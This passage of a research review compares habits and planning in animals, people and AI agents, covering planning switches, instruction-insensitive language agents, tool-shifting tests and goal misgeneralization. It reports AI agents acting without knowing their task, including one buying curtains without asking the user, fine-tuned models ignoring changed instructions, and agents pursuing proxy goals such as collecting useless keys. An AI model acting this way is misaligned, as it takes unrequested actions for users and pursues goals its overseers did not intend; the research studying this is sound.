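| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
| Steering freely to a goal | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

The times include planning. The switch beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks, although the advantage was small on two of them. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty score, the average time rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Removing the history raised it to 43.5, probably because the switch could no longer detect whether the reactive policy was making progress. However, removing the distance to the goal reduced the time for pushing boxes from 24.3 to 20.9, so the choice of inputs was not ideal.

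The switch also triggered planning less often when planning became more demanding, but it kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Adding a little randomness to the effects of actions raised the reactive share from about 45% to 70%. This affected long plans most, because the agent carried out each plan to the end without checking whether it was still on course.

In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's solutions. As it improved, the switch used the planner less and eventually stopped using it. Ending planning saves the most time if the world stays the same. But the reactive policy was learning only from new plans, so nothing corrected its errors once planning stopped. Labiosa and Hanna did not test whether the switch would detect a reactive policy that was getting worse.

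### Checking whether a plan is out of date

An agent can also make a plan, store it and check from time to time whether it still applies. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built for a simulated robot that rescues valuable objects from fire, flood and wind. Unlike many simulations, this one didn't pause while the language model was thinking. It ran at 30 frames a second, so 120 frames passed during GPT-5's average delay of 4 seconds. The delay cut the share of value that GPT-5 saved in the fire scenes from 73% to 35%.

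The agent gets an ordered list of objects to rescue from a language model and then works through it. As it does so, it calculates a staleness score for the plan, which is a weighted sum of the plan's age, how far the robot has moved, how much the objects have changed and how much the hazard has changed. When the score reaches 0.6, the agent replaces the plan. This agent saved 40% of the value on average, compared with 25% for the best language model that decided afresh each time. Adding a second language model to check the current action while the robot kept moving raised the figure to 44%. Without that check, the robot sometimes walked past nearby objects because they weren't next on its list.

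Zheng and colleagues did not test the agent without the staleness score, so it is unclear how much the score contributed. Because the score adds up changes, it could also easily miss a single small change that reverses the right answer, such as a cancelled order. If the four weights were equal and added up to 1, the score would rise by only 0.25 even if every object changed, which is not enough to trigger a new plan.

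*Reflex* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores short sequences of movements from a robot's past successes. When the robot meets a similar situation, the system blends the closest stored sequences and adjusts the result, without running most of the large network that originally produced them. On a real robot arm, this method supplied 79% of decisions and cut the time per decision from 66.5 to 21.8 milliseconds. The arm succeeded in 172 of 200 attempts, compared with 174 when it used the full network for every decision.

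The system returns control to the full network when the robot is progressing more slowly than it did in past successes, or when a set number of decisions has passed. In a simulated test with long tasks, stored movements alone succeeded 84.6% of the time. The progress check raised this to 86.2%, and adding the regular schedule raised it to 91.2%, close to the full network's 91.8%. Lin and colleagues also tried calling the full network whenever the situation looked too unfamiliar, but this took about 1.2 times as much computation as the schedule to reach the same success rate. One likely reason is that small errors can build up while each situation still looks familiar.

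The warehouse example shows why planning on a schedule can work. When cancellations come every 30 trips, always planning and never planning both cost 30 per cancellation. If the robot instead plans on every third trip and reuses the latest answer in between, it makes ten plans, which cost 10, and wastes an average of one trip before it plans again, which costs 6. The total is 16, and the robot doesn't need to detect anything unusual. This advantage disappears when cancellations are rarer. With one every 100 trips, even the best schedule costs about 32, slightly more than never planning, which still costs 30.

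The stored movements did much worse when Lin and colleagues altered the scenes, for example by changing the lighting or camera angle. Their success rate fell to 62.6%, compared with 79.5% for the full network. Recording three new runs in each altered scene raised the stored movements' rate to 74.9%, and adding the progress check raised it to 77.1%.

### When the switch is also a habit

Deciding whether to plan has to take less effort than planning, or there is no point in deciding. But calculating exactly how much planning would help can take as much effort as planning, and whether to do that calculation is another decision. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) suggests that the brain avoids this regress by using rough substitutes, such as the average reward, which indicates the value of time, and how much better the best action tends to be than a typical one, which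 indicates the value of choosing carefully. Both describe the environment in general, so neither would change when a customer cancels one order.

Kool and colleagues propose that an agent learns model-free when to plan, by storing how much reward it has obtained from planning and from using its stored response. Suppose the robot does this. Before the cancellation, its stored response has earned 10 per trip and planning has earned 9, after subtracting the effort of planning. With a learning rate of 0.1, one wasted trip lowers the value of using the stored response to 9, and a second lowers it to 8.1, so the robot plans on the third trip. It wastes two trips instead of five because it only has to learn that its usual response has stopped working, and planning then supplies the alternative. The robot still can't make this switch until it has failed and registered the failure.

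People also seem to learn how much to plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, gave 140 people the spaceship task without telling them that the starting pairs followed a pattern. The pair usually changed from trial to trial for one group, which made planning useful, and usually stayed the same for the other. In an identical second phase, the first group still relied more on planning, with an average weight of 0.79 compared with 0.67. A separate analysis of the choices did not detect the difference, so the effect needs confirming. If it is real, a tendency to plan or not can outlast the conditions that produced it, much as a habit does.

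When a stored response is wrong, the signals used to switch from habit to planning can be wrong too. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model, which estimates the value of planning entirely from the habit system's uncertainty. Telling someone that the rules have changed affects their planning system but not their habit system's uncertainty, so the model's estimate of the value of planning doesn't rise.

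The uncertainty score in Labiosa and Hanna's system could fail in the same way. For a choice between separate actions, the score is the entropy of the four networks' averaged probabilities, which is low when they all give the same action a high probability. If all four give going left a probability of 0.99, the score is about 0.06. The score can detect unfamiliar situations, but cancelling the order doesn't change how the junction looks, so unless the networks have learned to use the order list, their probabilities and the score will stay the same. The distance to the goal will also shrink as usual until the robot reaches a shelf it no longer has any reason to visit.

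A switch could instead check the relevant fact directly, for example by planning whenever the order list changes. This takes little computation and doesn't depend on the stored response's confidence, but someone has to know in advance which facts to check. The cost of a missed change depends on whether the robot can detect its mistake. Suppose cancellations come every 100 trips and the switch misses one in five. If the robot notices its wasted trips and corrects itself after five, the average cost is $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 1 = 6.8$ per cancellation, whereas planning on all 100 trips would cost 100. If the robot can't detect that its trips are wasted, each missed cancellation costs 600 and the average rises to 120.8, so it would do better to plan every time.

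## Context-insensitivity: what a stored response fails to notice

When the robot goes left after the cancellation, it still responds to its surroundings by slowing down at the junction, steering round the corner and keeping clear of the walls. Calling it "insensitive to context" is therefore too vague to test. A useful claim has to name which feature fails to affect the behaviour, and in what circumstances.

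### A definition

An action $A$ ignores a feature $G$, given the rest of the context $C$, when

$$P(A \mid C, G) = P(A \mid C)$$

In other words, learning $G$ doesn't help an observer who already knows $C$ predict the action. For example, $C$ could be the robot's arrival at the junction and $G$ the status of the left-hand order. If the robot goes left on 95% of trips whether the order is live or cancelled, its turn doesn't depend on the order's status. If it goes left on 95% of trips when the order is live and 80% when it is cancelled, its turn depends slightly on the status, and the gap of 15 percentage points measures how much.

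To apply the definition, an experimenter has to change $G$ while keeping $C$ the same. If no customer ever cancels, $G$ never varies, so the equation holds even for a perfect planner. The experimenter also needs enough trials. *Stimulus control of habits* warns that defining habits by insensitivity means relying on a null result, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

The equation doesn't specify what causes the behaviour or imply that it is a mistake, since the robot can safely ignore the colour of the parcel's label. Ignoring $G$ hurts performance only when the best action depends on it.

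Four features matter most here.

| Ignored feature | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| What the outcome is worth | The customer cancels the left-hand order |
| Whether the action still causes the outcome | A conveyor belt now brings the left-hand parcel to the packing desk |
| The instruction | The dispatcher tells the robot to fetch the right-hand parcel |
| The wider situation | Someone is standing on a ladder in the left corridor |

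An agent can respond to one of these and ignore another. The successor robot described earlier responded at once to a cancelled order but kept driving into a blocked corridor. Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation test the first two rows of the table. For language models, the instruction matters at least as much, because it is the main way people tell them what to do.

### Why habits depend on context and also ignore it

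Psychologists describe habits as strongly dependent on context, which is compatible with the account above because the two defining features that Wood and Rünger (2016) give in *Psychology of Habit* concern different variables. A habit has a recurring cue, which is part of $C$, and is insensitive to short-term changes in the current goal, $G$. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* makes the same distinction using correlations, since habitual actions correlate more strongly with features of the context and goal-directed actions with desired outcomes.

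Wood and Rünger describe a study in which researchers gave cinema-goers stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than people with a weak habit, even when they disliked it. People with the same strong habit ate little when they watched music videos in a meeting room. Disliking the popcorn had much less effect on how much they ate in the cinema than in the meeting room.

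*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments by Steinfeld and Bouton in which rats had a little training to press a lever for food in one box, then much more in a second box that looked, smelled and felt different. The experimenters then made the food repellent in both boxes. The rats kept pressing in the second box but pressed less in the first. Another group also pressed less when tested in a third box, where they had never pressed a lever. So the same rat's pressing can depend on the food's value in one box but not in another. A claim about what an agent ignores therefore has to specify $C$ as well as $G$, and a test in one setting may not predict behaviour in another.

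Changing the cue can therefore work where changing someone's mind does not. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* concludes that new intentions have limited effect on habit memories, whereas disrupting the cues helps. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation, then changes course when he reaches it. He already knew about the closure, but it became part of the cue once the closed door was in front of him.

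### Why training can leave a feature out

A network trained on demonstrations will use a feature only if the feature improves its predictions, and we can calculate the most that $G$ could contribute. Let $H(A \mid C)$ be the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only $C$, which is also the lowest average loss a network can reach using $C$ alone. The most it can gain by using $G$ as well is

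$$I(A; G \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid C, G)$$

Suppose the demonstrator goes right when the left-hand order is cancelled and left otherwise. Using the order's status lowers the loss at the junction by 0.69 nats if half the demonstrations include a cancellation, by 0.056 nats if only 1% do, and not at all if none do.

Varied training tasks don't fully solve this, because a demonstrator's earlier steps reveal the goal. Suppose a worker is told "fetch left" on half the trips and "fetch right" on the other half. At the junction, a network needs the instruction to predict the turn. Once the worker is in the left corridor, the network can predict the next step without the instruction. Most steps in a long task are like this, and in every demonstration the earlier steps match the instruction. The network therefore never trains on a case where someone changes the instruction after the robot has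 entered the left corridor. The result resembles one of Soar's over-general chunks, except that nobody can read the network's conditions to find the missing one.

Networks also sometimes learn a shortcut before they learn the full rule. In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, Villani, Daniels and colleagues trained language models on Nim, a game whose best strategy is known exactly and depends on a remainder after division. During training, performance could level off at a coarser version of the rule. By changing the order of the training examples, the researchers could implant a particular shortcut or help the model avoid it.

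Predictable rewards may have a related effect in animals. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever while a tone sounded. Rats that could earn food during every tone developed a habit, while rats that earned it during only half the tones stayed sensitive to the food's value, although both groups earned the same total number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

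### Language agents without a readable task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether language models would act without knowing their task. They took 400 situations from the middle of real runs in three simulated environments: a household, a set of science experiments and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, current observation and available actions unchanged. The prompt asked for some analysis, then either an action or a question for the user. Each of five models gave ten responses per situation. The table shows how often the models acted without asking what the task was.

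| Model | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models acted most often when the history suggested an obvious next step. In the household, for example, an agent that has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe would naturally open the safe. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in situations like this, but in only 28.9% when the history left the next object or destination open. We would expect this pattern from a network that learned to use the task only where the history didn't already settle the action, though Liu and colleagues didn't examine how GPT-5.6-Sol was trained.

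Some models acted even after writing that the task was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those responses it wrote that it lacked the requirements. A second model, used as a judge, rated all 920 actions as dependent on details the agent didn't have. In one case Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated, inferred that the user probably wanted grey because it had just selected grey curtains, and bought them.

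Carrying on when the instruction is unreadable can be sensible, because the history came from an agent pursuing the real task and is good evidence of what it was. Someone who takes over from a colleague who was holding a phone in front of a safe might reasonably open the safe. A careful planner that inferred the goal from the history would also act more often when the next step was obvious. Many of the actions were also harmless. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged the missing task in the household and acted anyway, the judge rated only about half of its actions as dependent on the missing details. Buying something is harder to defend, because the agent could have asked the user first.

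This excuse applies less to a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues started agents from the beginning of a task, with no helpful history, and gave them a damaged description of it. In the science environment, for example, an instruction to use the red box for one result and the green box for the other became an instruction to use "the box". Agents that asked for the missing information would receive the original task. Across all models and environments, agents asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 attempts. In the household environment, the damage did GPT-5.6-Sol little harm, because "kettle shelf" is clear enough. In the science environment, its success rate fell from 84% with the full description to 52% with the damaged one. It asked no question in 59 of the 62 attempts that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one.

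Even so, neither experiment tests the definition directly. Replacing the task with "xxxx" shows what an agent does when it has only $C$. To find out whether the agent ignores $G$, an experimenter has to give it a different, readable $G$ and see whether the action changes.

### Replacing one task with another

Liu and colleagues did this with smaller models that they trained themselves. They built 458 pairs of tasks in which the situation and history stayed the same, but the new task made the next recorded action wrong. For instance, the recorded action selects blue on a product page, but the new task asks for red. They ran the environment to confirm that the agent could still complete the new task from that point. The agent no longer has a good reason to rely on the history, because the new instruction is clear and contradicts it.

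They fine-tuned seven models, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, on demonstrations and measured how often each still chose the old action. The table gives the figures for four of them before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
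| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model it was tried on, raising its rate in the shop from 10.0% to 34.8%.

Some of the increase may be due to the model's poor performance before training. A model that chooses badly or formats its answer wrongly will rarely repeat the old action, so a low figure at that stage doesn't prove that the model was following the new task. But the figure also rose in 20 of 21 cases between the 20th training update and the 800th, when formatting was probably less of a problem.

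The insensitivity was also far from complete. After training on all three environments together, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 11.4% of its responses in the shop, while 77.8% matched an action the researchers had verified as right for the new task. The training was also narrow, since each model went through about 1,500 examples more than four times. These results show that fine-tuning can make a model less responsive to its instructions, but not how large the effect is in the biggest models, which train on far more varied data.

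The researchers also measured attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the network computes the next one. During fine-tuning, the average weight on the task description fell and the weight on the current observation rose. This fits the explanation that the models were relying more on context, but it is weaker evidence than the change in actions, because later tokens can also carry information about the task.

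Even when every demonstration began by restating the task, Qwen3-8B became more likely to repeat old actions as training went on. In one response, it correctly wrote that two phones had to go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. So a chain of thought that states the instruction doesn't by itself show that the instruction guided the action.

### A training penalty for ignoring the task

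If ordinary training gains nothing from using the task, developers can add a term that rewards it. Liu and colleagues take each recorded response and calculate the model's loss on it twice, once with the original task and once with a similar but different one. The ratio of the two losses is

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{different task}}}{L_{\text{original task}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the response is equally predictable under both tasks, so for that pair the model is ignoring the difference. The method compares $\rho$ with its value before fine-tuning, $\rho_0$, and adds a penalty if it has fallen:

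$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \max\left(0,\; \log \rho_0 - \log \rho\right)$$

The method uses $\lambda = 0.3$. Suppose a response starts with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 under the two tasks, so $\rho_0$ is 1.5. If training lowers the losses to 0.24 and 0.20, the response becomes more predictable under both tasks, but the ratio falls to 1.2, so the method adds a penalty of $0.3 \times \log(1.5/1.2) \approx 0.07$ to the loss. If the losses were instead 0.40 and 0.20, the ratio would be 2 and there would be no penalty.

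The penalty improved success on task types the models had not trained on. Averaged over the three environments, success rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Comparison tasks drawn at random gave almost no improvement, perhaps because the recorded response was already implausible under them.

These gains are modest, and old actions became less common but did not disappear. In a version for reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B repeated the old action in the shop 28.4% of the time with the penalty, 34.8% without it, and 10.0% before any training. The penalty only discourages $\rho$ from falling below its starting value, so it can preserve a model's responsiveness to the task but does little to increase it.

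### When the tools stop working

An agent may also ignore whether its action still has the intended effect. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave language models several groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without warning up to three times in 90 turns. The tool descriptions stayed the same, but every call to a tool that no longer worked returned a failure message. The test resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice when the sorting rule changes.

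That message makes the test easier than the devaluation test, in which the rat's lever delivers nothing, because Ye's agents received evidence of the change every time they made the wrong call.

Ye scored each run by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The table gives the average score and, for changes to a group that had never worked before, how often the agent used none of the working tools. The second figure in each cell is from runs with an added instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

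| Model | Score | Turns that left out the working tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

An agent can adapt to every change and still score low. If it always calls the working group along with one other group, its share is 0.5 each time, so it scores $0.5^3 = 0.125$ after three changes even though it completes every task. GPT-5.5 often behaved like this, trying several groups, which wastes calls but protects against the next change. In at least half of the periods after a change, the other three models used exactly the same combination of groups throughout, compared with 9% of periods for GPT-5.5. If that combination left out the working tools, the agent didn't complete the task. Some of these agents may never have settled on the earlier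 working group, in which case they were not repeating a choice that had once worked.

When the added one-sentence instruction told them to, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the failure messages and switched, so they were already able to do this but didn't by default. The same instruction had little effect on the other two models, and the test can't show whether they failed to register the failures or failed to act on them.

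### Planners with an out-of-date model

Like agents that rely on stored responses, agents that plan with a learned model of the world can ignore a change, even one they have seen. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for this called Local Change Adaptation. An agent learns a world with two goals, one worth 4 and the other worth 2, so from most places it should head for the first. The experimenters then cut the first goal's value to 1 and confine the agent to a small area around that goal, so it experiences the lower reward many times but never revisits the rest of the world. When they later start it outside that area, it should head for the goal worth 2, although it hasn't practised doing so since the change.

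The warehouse equivalent would be to keep the robot beside the left-hand shelf until it learns that the parcels there are nearly worthless, then return it to the loading bay. A robot with stored values would still turn left at the junction, because nothing has updated its stored value for that turn.

In a small grid, a program that learned the layout and replanned completely at every step chose correctly from the start. Q-learning lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps before it adjusted. A third program learned the same layout but updated only the value of its current location, and it lost about 1,700. Other programs learned to predict where they would be several steps later, but their predictions were based on the old policy, so they were wrong once the policy needed to change. The program that predicted five steps ahead lost about 34,800.

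MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches using its own learned model of a game, also fell short. On a task where a weak car must climb a hill, it lost about 2,200 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn to predict what they will see and what reward they will get. Both learned to move a simulated arm to the better target, but neither adapted when that target lost its value.

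Much of the trouble came from the large store of past experience on which these agents train their models. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, looked at what DreamerV2 predicted after the change. With a large store, old memories of the reward of 4 mixed with new ones of 1, and the agent expected about 2.5. That was still more than the other target's 2, so the agent kept going to the wrong target because it looked better by its own estimates. With a small store, it correctly expected 1 but had forgotten what the other target was worth. The agent was planning and ignored the change because its model was wrong, but an observer who saw only its movements could easily mistake them for a habit.

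To remedy this, they deleted only the old memories near new ones, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 then both came close to optimal performance. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got a similar improvement by giving each region of the world its own model, so that the agent could correct one without disturbing the others. The tasks were small, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still treats the question as open, and concludes from these tests that an agent may learn a model and search with it but be unable to revise just the part that has changed.

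Physical robots can adapt if they have time to practise. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a small car, controlled by a later version of Dreamer, that needed about 10,000 further steps to adjust to a single change in how it handled and about 40,000 to adjust from simulation to the real car. The experiments changed how the car moved but not its goal, and the paper leaves changes of goal to future work.

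## When a means becomes an end

An agent may keep doing something useless because it is repeating an old response, because it is planning from an out-of-date model, or because it has come to want the useless thing for its own sake. An observer can easily confuse these cases, but the agent behaves differently in each when an obstacle appears.

Suppose the left-hand parcels are in a locked cage, and the key hangs at the back of the warehouse, where the north and south aisles meet. The robot has always taken the north aisle because it is shorter. After hundreds of trips, the robot may have a stored response, such as turning into the north aisle whenever it reaches the entrance. It may have a stored liking, which is a high value attached to holding the key that doesn't specify a route to it. Or holding the key may be a goal, an outcome that the robot plans for.

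In one case, boxes block the north aisle. In a separate case, someone removes the lock from the cage, so the key no longer opens anything. The robot receives a notice each time.

| What the robot has stored | North aisle blocked | Lock removed |
|---|---|---|
| A response | Turns into the blocked aisle | Fetches the key |
| A liking | Tries things until it happens on the south aisle | Fetches the key |
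| A goal pursued for its own sake | Takes the south aisle | Fetches the key |
| A goal pursued as a means | Takes the south aisle | Leaves the key and goes to the cage |

Blocking the aisle distinguishes a habit from a goal, because a robot acting from habit repeats the same movement, while one pursuing a goal takes another route. It can't show whether the robot seeks the key for its own sake or only to open the lock. Removing the lock can show that, but a robot that still goes for the key could be acting from habit or pursuing a misplaced goal, so an experimenter needs both tests.

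The professor who walked to a closed entrance showed two of these cases in one morning. His route across campus was a stored response. According to Wood and colleagues, meeting the barrier then activated his goal of getting inside, and he headed for a doorway that was still open.

A stored liking can become a goal if a planner uses it. If the robot searches only as far as the key, it scores the whole plan by the stored value of holding the key, and will work out a clever route to a useless key. A longer search would reach the unlocked cage and show that the key adds nothing.

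### Motives that outlive their reasons

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the best-known statement of this idea, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then stop depending on it. Many psychologists at the time traced adult motives back to a few basic drives. For example, someone who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after growing rich, and a craftsman may keep to high standards when neither pay nor praise depends on them any more.

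These examples mix habits with goals. Allport later separated routines and addictions that persist from interests and values that have become part of who a person is. A retired sailor who paces the room as if on deck has kept a habit, while one who buys a boat has a goal.

Allport's examples are open to the same doubt as the devaluation experiments, in which some people kept working for a snack because they still wanted it. The sailor may miss the company or respect that came with the job, in which case the sea is still a means to those things. To show that a motive has become independent, an observer would have to remove everything else it might serve.

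Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* applies a related idea to evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar and fat because ancestors who ate them had more surviving children. But people eat chocolate because they like it, whether or not it leads to more descendants. Selection produced this liking over many generations, so no individual started with the goal of spreading genes and then forgot it. The liking can support both a habit, such as reaching into the biscuit tin, and a plan, such as driving to a shop that is still open.

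*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) makes the same comparison and suggests why such substitutes are easy to learn. Food and love are easier to recognise than reproductive success, and they give feedback much sooner. An agent with limited experience can even do better at its original objective by learning to pursue a substitute.

### Choosing a goal out of habit

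A person can also choose a goal without much thought and then plan carefully how to reach it. For example, someone who exercises after work out of habit may plan a new route to another gym when the usual one closes.

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris used a variation on the two-step task to test whether people work this way. Suppose a person has four options. A and C usually lead to a blue screen, B and D usually lead to a red one, and each option has the same small chance of leading to a green screen. On one trial the person chooses A, lands on green by chance and wins. On the next, A isn't available, and the person must choose between C and D.

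That win gives a planner no reason to prefer C or D, because both are equally likely to lead to green. A learner that reinforces single actions also has no reason to prefer either, since it has reinforced only A. But if the person chose A in order to reach blue, the win may have reinforced the goal of reaching blue. The person would then choose C because it also leads to blue, even though they did not choose C last time. Cushman and Morris found this pattern in people's choices. People used their knowledge of the options to pursue the reinforced goal, even though it did not help predict the next win.

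"Habitual" here means model-free, but a model-free choice is not necessarily a habit. The experiment shows that reward can directly strengthen the choice of a goal within a short session, but not that the choice would persist if the goal lost its value after long practice. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, defend the opposite arrangement, in which a planner selects stored sequences of actions. The two accounts are compatible. For example, a commuter may set off for the office without considering whether to go, plan a route around roadworks, and change gear without thinking.

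### Keys and chests

In 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested what became the best-known demonstration in AI, and Langosco and colleagues later built it. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing.

The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, an agent can use every key to open a chest, so collecting them all is a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys are useless.

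In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They report the behaviour as routine but give no rate for it in the main account of the experiment.

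The agent found the keys even though every maze was new, so it was not repeating a fixed series of movements, the simplest kind of stored response. But the experiment did not test whether it planned a path to each key or had learned a general rule for moving towards key-shaped objects. Its attempts to reach the pictures fit the rule better, because a planner with a good model of the game would have predicted that it could not reach them.

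*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal of opening chests with one that also rewards collecting keys. In training mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent with the second goal collects keys earlier than it should, but it still opens chests, so its behaviour is usually similar to that of an agent with the true goal. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours and delays opening the chests. Training could in principle have corrected the goal, but doing so would have increased the reward only slightly.

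Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the difference between a goal and a memorised route. They compare two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. Either the agent is heading for a particular square, or it is following an arbitrary rule that gives a direction for each square. In paths they constructed, the probability that the agent was heading for a particular square was 0.9999 when the target moved and the agent kept going to the old location, and about 0.07 when the starting point moved and an agent that had memorised a route got stuck. The method can identify paths that look directed at a goal, but it can't determine whether the agent chose them by planning. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

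Another of their experiments separated a stored liking from a stored response inside one agent. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's *critic* estimated the value of each situation, and its *actor* chose the movements and learned from the critic's estimates. After training, the critic gave the end of the level almost the same high value with or without a visible coin. The actor ran to the end and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere.

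The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor that pursued what the critic valued should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and in training the actor's movement had always matched the critic's values. Knowing what an agent values is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, even when those values helped train its actions.

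In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In those levels, the agent could benefit from distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. However, the designers had to know which distinction mattered.

### What earlier training leaves behind

When training has several stages, a goal that one stage rewards may persist into the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents that searched small mazes for an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for any other step. The researchers first trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents.

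Brown and Young measured what the 108 agents had come to prefer by putting each agent in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, 100 times each, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. The preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent predicted, with 90% accuracy, which object of a new pair the agent would choose more often.

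Training history affected what the agents valued. They kept valuing the features of their first object after training on a second one that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage of training. They also valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value $w$ and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training raises those values until the rewarded object reaches a fixed total $V$. If all features are equally easy to learn and the agent never confuses them, the update is

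$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{V - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature the rewarded object has and a 0 for the rest. The fraction divides whatever value is still missing equally between the object's features.

Suppose $V$ is 4 and the agent first trains on a red cross. Red and cross each get a value of 2. The second stage rewards a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the remaining 2, raising cross to 3 and black to 1. Black would have reached 2 if the agent had trained on the black cross alone. Red stays at 2 because nothing in the second stage lowered it. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent now prefers the red one, although its most recent training rewarded a black object.

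The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and in the experiments shape generally had more influence than colour. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences. Each agent trained only once, and all used the same kind of network.

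The experiment shows that later training can leave an earlier goal in place, as it did with red, if it never penalises pursuing that goal. It doesn't show a means turning into an end, because none of these objects was a means to another. But if an agent had already come to value a means as an end, later training could leave that goal in place in the same way.

### A small reward for the means

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a mistake in the reward function itself, and shows that rewarding a means even slightly for its own sake can produce the worst possible behaviour.

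The example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. The agent can move or stay. Each time it tries to move out of the common state, it reaches the means with only a small probability, $\epsilon$. It can move straight from the means to the end, and it returns from the end to the common state. The end gives a reward of $M$, the means gives $-1$, and the common state gives 0.

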